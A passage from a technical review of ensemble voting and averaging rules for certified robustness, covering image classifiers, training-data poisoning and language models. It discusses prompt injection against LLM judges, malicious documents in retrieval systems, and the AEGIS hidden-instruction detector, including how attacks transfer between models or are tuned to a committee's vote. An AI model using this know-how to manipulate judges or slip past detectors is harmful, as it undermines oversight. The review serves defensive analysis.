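However, adding separate bounds can greatly underestimate the ensemble's margin. Suppose two sub-models have margins of 1 + 40t and 1 − 40t, where an attacker controls t between −0.03 and 0.03. Each margin can fall to −0.2, so the separate bounds add up to −0.4 and prove nothing. But one margin rises as the other falls, so their sum is always 2. To prove this, the verifier has to treat the ensemble as one large network with a shared input. Mangal and colleagues describe this as the usual approach to certifying ensembles that average logits.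 It requires the sub-models' weights or many extra runs, and it no longer allows combining sub-models that have different verifiers.

Joint verification would sometimes help with a vote too. If the example had a third sub-model with a constant margin of 0.1, at most one sub-model would be wrong at a time, so the vote would always be A. But only the third sub-model could be certified on its own, so the counting condition would fail. However, a verifier that encodes a vote must consider many possible combinations of votes, while an average only adds one layer to the end of the network.

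Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025) chose averaging for that reason in *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*. They trained small networks on MNIST digits and asked whether replacing one of five with a faulty network, trained without three of the ten digits, could change the ensemble's answer on any input. In tests on real digits, the replacement never lowered average accuracy by more than 0.16 points. But for most of the ensembles on which the verifier finished, it found an artificial input where the replacement changed the answer.

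This result may partly reflect the rule they verified. They averaged probabilities in their tests, but the verifier could not handle softmax, so they gave it summed logits instead. Counterexamples are easier to find this way because a replaced sub-model can contribute any amount to the sum. They are also easier to find because the search covered inputs that look nothing like digits. For ensembles of convolutional networks, the verifier ran out of memory every time, even though each network had at most a few thousand parameters.

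### Conditions for a weighted average

*On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows what an averaged ensemble needs to be robust. Its weighted ensemble adds the sub-models' probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed positive weight. Softmax averaging is the case where the weights are equal.

Take the correct class and one wrong class. Let g be the weighted average of the sub-models' probability gaps between the two on the unaltered image, and let G be the weighted average of the gradients of those gaps. Assume that each sub-model is β-smooth, which means that the gradient of any of its outputs changes by at most β for each unit of distance. The ensemble is certain to resist every change shorter than r if, for each wrong class,

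```
length of G  ≤  g/r − β×r
```

and it can be that robust only if, for each wrong class,

```
length of G  ≤  g/r + β×r
```

Both inequalities come from following the gap along a straight line. If G stayed constant, a change of length r in the worst direction would lower the gap from g to g − r × (length of G). The gradient may change along the line, but smoothness limits the resulting error to β × r² in either direction. Requiring the lowest gap within this error range to be at least zero gives the first inequality, and requiring the highest to be at least zero gives the second.

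The length of the average gradient matters more than the lengths of the individual gradients. If two equally weighted sub-models each have a gap of 0.6 and a gradient of length 1.5, with β = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the two thresholds are 1.3 and 1.7.

- If the gradients point the same way, their average has length 1.5, which lies between the thresholds. The conditions don't decide whether the ensemble is robust.
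- If they are perpendicular, the average has length 1.06, and the ensemble is certainly robust.
- If they are opposite, they cancel.

This is the mathematical case for diversity training, and the same formula shows that larger gaps also help. The paper calls its conditions "sufficient and necessary", but they are two separate conditions, one sufficient and the other necessary, and the cases between them are undecided. This undecided zone is 2βr wide, so it grows with the size of the change.

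Yang and colleagues also study the max-margin ensemble, which follows whichever sub-model has the largest gap between its top two classes. For two sub-models, they derive conditions of very similar form. This is expected, because with two sub-models and two classes the more confident sub-model also decides the average. With more sub-models, the two rules can give different answers. If three sub-models have probability gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.6, averaging gives the correct answer with a mean gap of 0.13, but the max-margin ensemble follows the third sub-model and is wrong. An attacker can therefore defeat the max-margin ensemble by giving just one sub-model a large enough gap in favour of the wrong class. This is consistent with their proof that the weighted ensemble is the more robust of the two when adversarial examples transfer poorly between sub-models.

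### A vote over noisy copies

Ordinary networks are not smooth enough for the conditions to say much, so Yang and colleagues combined them with randomized smoothing, the method in which a classifier votes on many noisy copies of one image. Cohen and colleagues proved its standard guarantee in 2019. Let p_A be the share of all possible noisy copies that the classifier assigns to class A, and p_B the share of the runner-up. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel, the smoothed answer stays A for every change whose Euclidean length is less than

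```
R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]
```

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Practitioners usually replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, a p_A of 80% gives a radius of 0.21, 95% gives 0.41, and 99% gives 0.58.

The proof assumes the worst arrangement of the classifier's errors, which is a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the image moves. A loses votes faster in this arrangement than in any other. If A starts with 95% of the votes, its share falls to 80% after a move of 0.2 and to 50% after a move of 0.41.

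The certification procedure can only estimate p_A from a limited number of noisy copies, so it uses a high-confidence lower bound on p_A. This limits the radius even when every copy votes for A. If all 1,000 copies vote for A, then p_A is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.62 for σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, the radius would be 0.95.

These radii can't be compared directly with the pixel limits used elsewhere. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74. A certified radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about 2.3/255 per value if all values change equally.

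### Averaging inside the smoothing

The guarantee holds for any classifier that labels the noisy copies, including an ensemble with any combination rule. The rule merges the sub-models' outputs into one label for each copy, and the smoothing then counts those labels over the copies.

Combining the sub-models on each noisy copy can give a larger radius than smoothing each one separately and then voting. Suppose three sub-models each label 90% of the noisy copies as A, with σ = 0.25. Each has a radius of 0.32 when smoothed alone, and a final vote among them also has a radius of 0.32. If they instead vote on every copy and their errors are independent, the majority label is A on 97.2% of copies and the radius rises to 0.48. If all three make errors on the same copies, the radius stays at 0.32.

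Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, average the logits on each copy. Their explanation for why this helps concerns the margin between A and another class, which varies from one noisy copy to the next. Averaging leaves its mean unchanged but reduces its variance. If k sub-models have margins with equal variance, and the correlation between any two of them is ζ, then

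```
variance of the averaged margin / variance of one margin  =  (1 + ζ×(k − 1)) / k
```

With ζ = 0 the ratio is 1/k. With ζ = 0.5 it is 0.67 for three sub-models and 0.55 for ten, and it never falls below 0.5. As k grows, the ratio approaches ζ, so most of the benefit comes from the first few sub-models. Horváth and colleagues apply the formula separately to variation from noise on the image and variation from chance differences in training, each with its own correlation.

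If there are two classes and the margin is normally distributed, A's share of the votes is Φ(mean/spread), where the spread is the standard deviation of the margin over the noisy copies. The radius is therefore σ × mean/spread. A sub-model with a mean margin of 1 and a spread of 1 gives A 84% of the votes and, at σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.25. Averaging ten such sub-models with ζ = 0.5 lowers the spread to 0.74, which gives A 91% of the votes and a radius of 0.34. Drawing more noisy copies cannot produce this gain, because it only makes the estimate of the original 84% more precise.

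Averaging doesn't help on an image where the mean margin is negative. The lower variance then makes the ensemble more consistently wrong, and it may certify the wrong class with a larger radius.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Horváth and colleagues found that ensembles of three to ten networks raised the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over that of the strongest member. Ensembling helped even when the networks differed only in their random seeds. Because certification already runs a classifier thousands of times per image, they also reduced the computation it needs. They stop sampling early when a predetermined radius is easy to certify, which cut the average time by a factor of up to 55. They also run a few members of the ensemble first, and the rest only if those disagree.

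They chose logit averaging with equal weights because it performed well in their comparison of combination rules and is simple to analyse. They call it "soft voting", though most papers use that term for averaging probabilities. The variance argument also applies to averaged probabilities and vote shares, which follow the same formula with their own means, variances and correlations. It therefore shows why an ensemble helps smoothing, but not which rule to use.

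*Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* averages probabilities inside the smoothing and gets a certificate of the same form. Its method, EsbRS, can combine sub-models trained by different methods, but according to the paper, such an ensemble can do worse than one of its members. Suppose two sub-models have uncorrelated margins with the same mean and variances of 1 and 9. Their equal average has a variance of 2.5, which is worse than using the first sub-model alone. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would reduce the variance to 0.9. EsbRS uses the theory to set such weights for each input, and the paper reports certified radii up to 8% and 15% larger than those of two earlier training methods.

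*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) imitates an ensemble with one network. It cuts overlapping patches from an image, enlarges them, classifies each, and merges the outputs by taking the mean or maximum for each class. It reports better certificates than earlier smoothing methods, without retraining the network. However, one step of the argument is doubtful, because the published procedure draws separate noise for each patch, while the standard theorem concerns noise added to one input. A pixel that lies in four patches appears four times in what the network receives, so changing it by 0.1 moves that larger input by 0.2, even before the enlargement. The formula would overstate the safe distance for the original image unless the radius is reduced to allow for this.

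Yang and colleagues certified 21.9% of CIFAR-10 images at a Euclidean distance of 1.5 with a single smoothed network and 24.2% with a plain average of three, a gain of 2.3 points. Training the three networks for diverse gradients and large margins raised the figure by another 6.1 points, to 30.3%.

### Attackers who corrupt the training data

An attacker may also tamper with the training data, which researchers call poisoning. A few planted images can affect everything a network learns, and the certificates above don't protect against this because they treat the trained sub-models as fixed.

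Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020) takes a majority vote among sub-models to limit the damage from changes to the training data. A fixed formula assigns each training example to exactly one group, based only on the example's content. The developer trains one sub-model on each group, with no randomness that depends on the other groups, so adding or deleting one training example can affect only one sub-model.

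If A beats B by 30 votes to 11, an attacker who controls nine sub-models can at best narrow the result to 21 to 20, and A still wins. With ten, B would win by 21 to 20. The answer therefore provably survives any nine insertions or deletions. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old version may belong to one group and the new version to another, so the answer survives any four replacements. The proof assumes that a corrupted sub-model can give any answer. It needs no verifier and works for any kind of classifier.

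Logit summation allows no such guarantee, because one corrupted sub-model with large enough logits could outweigh the other 40. Softmax averaging does allow one, which may be better or worse than the guarantee for majority voting. Suppose there are two classes and each of the 30 sub-models that favor A adds 0.8 to A's lead in summed probability. If each of the other 11 subtracts 0.8, the lead is 15.2. Corrupting one of the 30 lowers it by at most 1.8, so A still wins after eight corruptions, one fewer than with majority voting. If the other 11 are less confident and each subtracts only 0.2, the lead is 21.8 and A still wins after twelve.

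Partitioning lowers accuracy because each sub-model learns from only part of the data, just 2% with 50 groups. Using more groups means that one bad example corrupts a smaller share of the votes, but it also weakens the sub-models and narrows the winning class's lead. Finite Aggregation, a refinement from 2022, divides the data more finely and trains each sub-model on several of the pieces. The sub-models then share some data, so the proof has to account for which sub-models each example can affect.

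Run-Off Election, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes the combination rule. In a plain vote, a sub-model that picks class C doesn't affect the contest between classes A and B, even though its logits rank the two. Run-Off Election first counts votes as usual and keeps the two leading classes. In a second round, each sub-model votes for whichever of those two it gives the higher logit.

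Suppose that 20 of 50 sub-models choose A, 17 choose B and 13 choose C. Under a plain vote, A survives only one corruption, because two could put B ahead by 19 to 18. If 12 of the 13 sub-models that chose C prefer A to B, A wins a second round against B by 32 to 18, and an attacker would need to corrupt seven sub-models just to tie it. The attacker could instead keep A out of the second round with four corruptions, because moving four votes from A to C leaves A with 16 and both rivals with 17. If A would also beat C by 32 to 18, A survives three corruptions under the two-round rule, compared with one under a plain vote.

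This rule uses the logits but does not weight votes by confidence. It compares two logits within the same sub-model, so multiplying all of a sub-model's logits by ten does not change its vote, and a corrupted sub-model still has only one vote in each round. The gain depends on how many sub-models vote for classes outside the top two in the first round. With only two classes, the second round repeats the first.

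### Do more voters make an attack exponentially harder?

Counting arguments like these hold against any attacker within the stated limits. Other proofs estimate the probability that an attack fools a majority. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for models from a Rashomon set, the set of all models of a given type that are nearly as accurate as the best one.

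Suppose an attack fools each of k models with probability at most p, where p is below one half, and the failures are independent. They prove that the probability of fooling the majority is at most

```
( 2 × √(p × (1 − p)) )^k
```

The number in the outer brackets is less than 1, so the bound shrinks exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.3, the bound is 38% for 11 models and 0.015% for 101. This is Condorcet's theorem applied to attacks, and it also depends on independence.

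Hsu and colleagues note that adversarial examples often transfer between models, and they prove a second bound for correlated failures. If the correlation between any two models' failures is at most ρ, the probability of fooling the majority is at most V/(V + (½ − p)²), where V = p × (1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)/k. The last factor of V is the variance ratio from the smoothing argument, which approaches ρ rather than zero as k grows. The table gives the bound for p = 0.3.

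| Correlation ρ | 11 models | 101 models | Unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 36% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 73% | 72% |

At a correlation of 0.1, the bound never falls below the 30% failure rate of a single model, however many models vote. The break-even correlation is about 0.08. At that level, an image that fools one model fools any given other model about 36% of the time, compared with 30% if the models were independent. These are upper bounds, so the real failure rate may be much lower, but they can't support a claim that the failure rate falls exponentially as models are added unless transfer is almost absent.

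Even if the models failed independently, an attacker who searches for a successful perturbation could still defeat the ensemble. Both bounds cover only one perturbation per input, produced by a procedure that fools each model less than half the time. Suppose any single perturbation has a 1% chance of fooling each of three models, independently. Its chance of fooling at least two of them is only about 0.03%, but an attacker who knows the models and can try 10,000 unrelated perturbations would still find one that does so about 95% of the time. Searching with gradients is far more efficient than random trials.

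Hsu and colleagues argue that attacking many diverse models at once takes a lot of computation and that a suitable perturbation may not exist. In their main experiments, they attacked the best small decision tree and found that trees whose answers differed more from it usually stayed more accurate on the resulting examples. This supports switching to another model after the first is attacked, but it doesn't test a vote against an attacker who targets the vote. For neural networks, a single gradient step can attack all the sub-models at once, which takes much less computation.

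The three TRADES models of 2020 allow a rough check. If each were as robust as the best of them (54.1%) and they failed independently, their majority vote would keep about 56.1% accuracy. It actually kept 54.9%, a gain of 0.8 points over the best model instead of the predicted 2.0.

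## Does the choice of rule matter for language models?

An image classifier returns a score for each class on a fixed list, so a developer can choose any of the three rules. Developers often can't use one or two of these rules with language models, whatever the effect on robustness, because the models don't always share a list of classes or provide their scores.

### What is left to combine

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Two models with different vocabularies have no common set of logits to add. One may treat a long word as a single token while the other splits it into three, so after a few steps the models are at different positions in the sentence.

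Many commercial services also return only the finished text. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) notes that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus don't give access to their probabilities at each step. An ensemble of such models can combine only their text, and free text has no classes to vote on. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so a vote needs an extra step that sorts the answers into classes, and that step can make mistakes.

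| What the system combines | Majority vote | Averaged probabilities | Summed logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts of model judges | Yes | Only if the judges return probabilities | Only if the judges return logits |
| Next tokens, same vocabulary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Next tokens, different vocabularies | Not directly | Not directly | Not directly |
| Finished free-text answers | After sorting into classes | No | No |
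| Scores of safety classifiers | Yes, with a threshold for each | Yes | Yes, if the scales match |

### Committees of model judges

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade the answers of another. An attacker can hide text in an answer to push the judge towards a favourable verdict. Because judges choose their verdicts from a short list, developers can combine the verdicts of several judges by vote, even if the judges have different vocabularies and their logits are unavailable.

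Maloyan tested such committees with members from different model families. The most vulnerable judge, Gemma-3-4B, gave the attacker's verdict in up to 73.8% of cases when it judged alone. Committees of five to seven models lowered the attack success rate by 47 to 55 percentage points, and with seven models it was 19.3%.

Condorcet's theorem can't explain this drop, because the attack pushed Gemma's accuracy well below one half. A majority vote of seven independent judges as weak as Gemma would give the attacker's verdict about 92% of the time. The thesis attributes the gain to the differences between the models.

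Part of the gain may come from adding better judges. If the attack fooled each of the other six judges 29% of the time, independently, a vote of all seven would fail about 19% of the time, close to the measured figure. In that case, replacing Gemma with any one of the six would lower the rate from 74% to 29%, so voting would account for only about 10 of the 55 percentage points of the reduction. Comparing the committee with its best member, as the image studies did, would separate the two effects.

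Attacks also transfer between judges, and the thesis reports a transfer rate of up to 62.6% between open models. At that rate, if the other two judges failed independently, an attack that fooled one of three judges would fool at least one of the others, and so win the vote, about 86% of the time. A committee of similar open models might therefore add little protection.

The thesis also proves the counting guarantee for majority votes, but the guarantee covers only input changes within a fixed distance, such as a limited number of edits. An injected instruction can be much longer than that, so the proof doesn't apply to the attacks in the experiment. The measured rates come from a fixed family of attacks, and an attack tuned to the committee's combined verdict could succeed more often.

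### Averaging the next-token probabilities

Maloyan makes a separate argument for averaging probabilities. It measures how far a small change to the input shifts a model's next-token probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This number is 0 when two probability lists are identical and 1 bit when they have no token in common. The argument compares the models along one fixed output text and averages the divergence over its tokens. If the ensemble averages the models' probabilities with fixed weights, then

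```
ensemble's divergence  ≤  w_1 × D_1 + ... + w_M × D_M
```

where D_m is the divergence of model m and w_m its weight. For example, if three equally weighted models have divergences of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30 bits, the average shifts by at most 0.12 bits. The inequality follows from the joint convexity of the divergence, which means that mixing two pairs of probability lists in the same proportions can't increase the average distance between them.

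Logit averaging has no such guarantee. Suppose there are two models and two possible tokens, "yes" and "no". The first model favours "no" by a logit margin of 10 on both versions of the input. The second favours "yes" by 8 on the original and by 12 on the altered version. Neither model's probabilities change noticeably, since the second already gave "yes" a probability above 99.9%. Averaging the probabilities keeps "yes" at about 50%, but averaging the logits moves it from 27% to 73%.

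The guarantee is only that the ensemble is no worse than its average member, so one steady model may do better alone. The average divergence can also be small even when the answer changes decisively. If one token in a 100-token answer switches from a certain "yes" to a certain "no", and nothing else changes, the average divergence is just 0.01 bits. The thesis therefore leaves open how to turn a limit on this divergence into a limit on harmful outputs.

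### One answer per document

Retrieval systems search for documents and give them to a language model along with the question. If all the documents go into one prompt, a single malicious one can influence the whole answer. The alternative is to run the model once per document and merge the results. Each run then acts as a sub-model, and a malicious document can corrupt only its own run. RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, does this by merging either keywords or next-token probabilities.

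The keyword merge is a form of voting in which each run can support several words. The system counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword, keeps the keywords that appear in enough of them, and has the model write a final answer from that list. Suppose there are ten documents, two of them malicious, and a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be kept.

- A keyword in at least three of the eight honest answers always stays.
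- A keyword in none of the honest answers can get at most two votes, so it never stays.
- A keyword in one or two honest answers is borderline, and the attacker can decide whether it stays.

With four borderline keywords, the attacker can produce at most 16 different lists. A tester who knows the right answer can run the final step on all 16. If the answer is right every time, no text in those two documents can make it wrong, as long as the final step always gives the same answer for the same list. A tester who doesn't know which two documents an attacker might replace has to repeat this for all 45 possible pairs.

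The other merge happens while the answer is being written. At each step, every run receives the question, its own document and the answer so far, and the system averages the runs' next-token probabilities. It can do this because the runs use the same model and so share a vocabulary. In the summed probabilities, each malicious document can reduce the honest runs' lead for one token over another by at most 1. If eight honest runs each give the right token 0.8 and its closest rival 0.1, the lead is 5.6. Two malicious documents can reduce that lead by at most 2, so they can't overturn it, but they may be able to overturn a lead of 1.5 when the honest runs are split.

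For a long answer, the top token's lead has to be large enough at every step. One weak step lets the attacker choose a token, and all later steps continue from the attacker's text. The keyword merge avoids this because it counts only once, but it discards the order and wording of the separate answers. Summing the logits would give no guarantee, just as it gives none against poisoned training data.

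These guarantees assume a limit on the number of malicious documents but not on what they contain. They therefore hold even against attacks designed for the merged system, unless the search returns more of the attacker's documents than the proof allows. The method can also give worse answers to ordinary questions, because a run that sees only one document can't connect a fact in it with a fact in another.

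### Soft and hard votes in a safety detector

A safety classifier decides whether a text is harmful or acceptable. With two classes, all three rules are available. Missing a harmful text and flagging an acceptable one rarely matter equally, so the number of votes required to raise an alarm can matter more than the choice between voting and averaging. Suppose three classifiers each miss 10% of harmful texts and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable ones, with independent errors. If one vote raises an alarm, the system misses 0.1% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable ones. If two votes are required, it misses 2.8% and wrongly flags 0.03%.

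In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) combine detectors within a single model. Their system, AEGIS, looks for instructions hidden in web pages, emails or other outside text. At each of several layers, it scores how closely the model's internal activity resembles the activity an instruction produces. It then combines these scores in one of two ways.

- In the hard vote, a layer votes for an alarm if its score exceeds a threshold set on harmless texts. AEGIS raises the alarm if enough layers agree.
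- In the soft vote, AEGIS converts each score to the number of standard deviations above that layer's average on harmless texts. It adds these numbers and compares the total with one threshold.

Despite its name, the soft vote is closer to logit summation than to softmax averaging. The standardised scores have no upper or lower limit, so one layer with an extreme score can outweigh the others. But standardising removes the differences in scale that can make logit summation fragile.

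The hard and soft votes can disagree. Suppose scores on harmless texts follow a bell curve, the layers are independent, and each threshold allows 5% false alarms. A layer then votes for an alarm if its score is above 1.64 standard deviations, and the soft total for three layers has to exceed 2.85. Scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 produce no hard votes but a soft total of 4.5, so only the soft vote raises an alarm. Scores of 1.8, 1.8 and −1 produce two hard votes but a soft total of 2.6, so only the hard vote raises an alarm. The soft vote is better at detecting a weak signal that appears in every layer, which is Chen and colleagues' main argument for it.

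In the experiment on Qwen3-4B, the choice of rule made little difference. Both voting rules were more than 97% accurate and had steadier false-alarm rates than single layers. The number of layers sometimes mattered much more. On Llama 3.1-8B, going from three to seven layers lowered the share of missed attacks from 22.3% to 3.9% for the attack that combines several techniques, while false alarms rose from 1.2% to 2.0%.

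With its default soft vote, AEGIS on Qwen3-4B missed at most 0.21% of attacks of any type. The paper's text gives a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged) of 0.29%, but its results table gives 2.9%. The higher figure is probably correct, because it matches the reported accuracy of about 98.5%.

The paper also proves an upper bound on the hard vote's false-alarm rate, assuming that the layers err independently. If each of three layers wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts and an alarm takes two votes, the bound is about 10%, which is higher than a single layer's 5% rate. With seven layers and four votes, the bound is 2.2%. The layers of one network process the same text in sequence, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The paper acknowledges that its bound may be too optimistic. A second proof shows how large a disturbance of the model's internal activity must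 be to cause a false alarm. Neither proof establishes a limit on how many attacks AEGIS misses.

Chen and colleagues tested eight existing attacks in their standard settings. The data they sampled to build the detector also included examples of two of these attacks. They didn't test an attack designed for AEGIS, so the low miss rates may not hold against an attacker who knows how it combines its layers.

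### Votes over altered copies of code

A developer who can't see a model's scores can still take a majority vote of its answers to several versions of one input. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that analyse program code, for example to detect defects. An attacker can mislead such a model by renaming variables and functions, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The paper's defence, ENBECOME, makes 100 copies of the code, randomly changes characters in about 90% of the names in each copy, and takes a majority vote of the model's answers.

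The table shows results for defect detection under ALERT, an attack that replaces names. Each cell gives the figure without the defence, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered code | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 61.9% → 62.2% | 46.8% → 8.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.3% → 63.1% | 79.1% → 25.5% |
| CodeT5 | 64.2% → 63.6% | 77.9% → 13.3% |
| StarCoder | 50.1% → 49.0% | 86.5% → 30.0% |
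| CodeLlama | 48.2% → 45.8% | 68.7% → 28.7% |

The average success rate of three attacks on CodeBERT fell from 42.4% to 9.7%. The paper's abstract reports an accompanying 0.29-point loss of accuracy, but its results show a gain of that size. The figures for StarCoder and CodeLlama, the two large language models in the table, are weak evidence about robustness in practice. The task has two possible answers, so an accuracy near 50% is about what guessing would achieve on balanced data.

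Using 1,000 copies worked no better than using 100, because extra copies only make the estimate of the vote share more precise. Even with 100 copies, processing each program took 0.7 seconds, compared with about 0.01 seconds for models protected by extra training.

Han and colleagues also calculate a guarantee, which on average covers changes to 1.63 of the 6.55 names in a program. This is an average, so some programs may have no guarantee at all. The proof also seems to have a gap. It treats a changed name as erased, so that the original and the attacked program can produce identical copies, but the defence only inserts, replaces or deletes characters. If the attacker renames "env" to "mp3", a copy may contain "mpQ3", which still shows part of the attacker's choice. Unless the defence replaces the whole name, the two sets of copies can differ in ways the proof doesn't account for.

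The paper reports no attack designed for the vote and doesn't compare voting with averaged probabilities. As in the 2021 tests on text classifiers, some of the apparent gain could therefore come from using attacks that work badly against votes. The results still show that random renaming disrupts many adversarial examples made by existing methods.

### When some of the agents are adversarial

Some systems combine reports from agents that may belong to different organisations. An attacker who controls an agent doesn't need an adversarial example, because the attacker can make the agent report any probability. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) tested three combination rules with ten agents, up to six of them adversarial. The agents were classifiers that looked for network intrusions in tables of data, not language models, but the arithmetic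 would be the same for any agents that report probabilities.

The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. The median takes the middle report. The third rule learns a weight for each agent from cases with known answers, by checking how much worse the combined prediction is without that agent. The table shows the share of intrusions that each rule missed. Without adversarial agents, all three missed 1.2% to 1.3%.

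| Adversarial agents' reports | Number out of ten | Learned weights | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 4 | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Always 1% | 5 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 26.8% |
| Reversed probabilities | 4 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed probabilities | 5 | 1.6% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| Reversed probabilities | 6 | 1.7% | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The trimmed mean and the median protect well against a minority of adversarial agents but not when half the agents are adversarial. If five honest agents report a probability p for an intrusion and five adversarial ones report 1 − p, the median of the ten reports is 0.5. Trimming two reports from each end leaves three of each kind, so the trimmed mean is also 0.5. The decision is close to random, which fits the miss rates of 47% and 49%. With six adversarial agents, the middle reports are mostly false.

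A rule with learned weights can work despite an adversarial majority because it doesn't weight all agents equally. An agent that reliably reports the opposite of the truth soon loses its influence. But when six agents always reported 1%, this rule also missed every intrusion.

The learned weights depend on labelled cases in which the adversarial agents already misbehave. All three attacks in the experiment followed a fixed strategy, so an agent's past reports predicted its later ones well. Wang didn't test agents that adapt to the rule, for example by reporting honestly while the system sets the weights and falsely afterwards. The trimmed mean and the median don't use an agent's past record, so they would tolerate an adversarial minority just as well if it changed its behaviour in this way.
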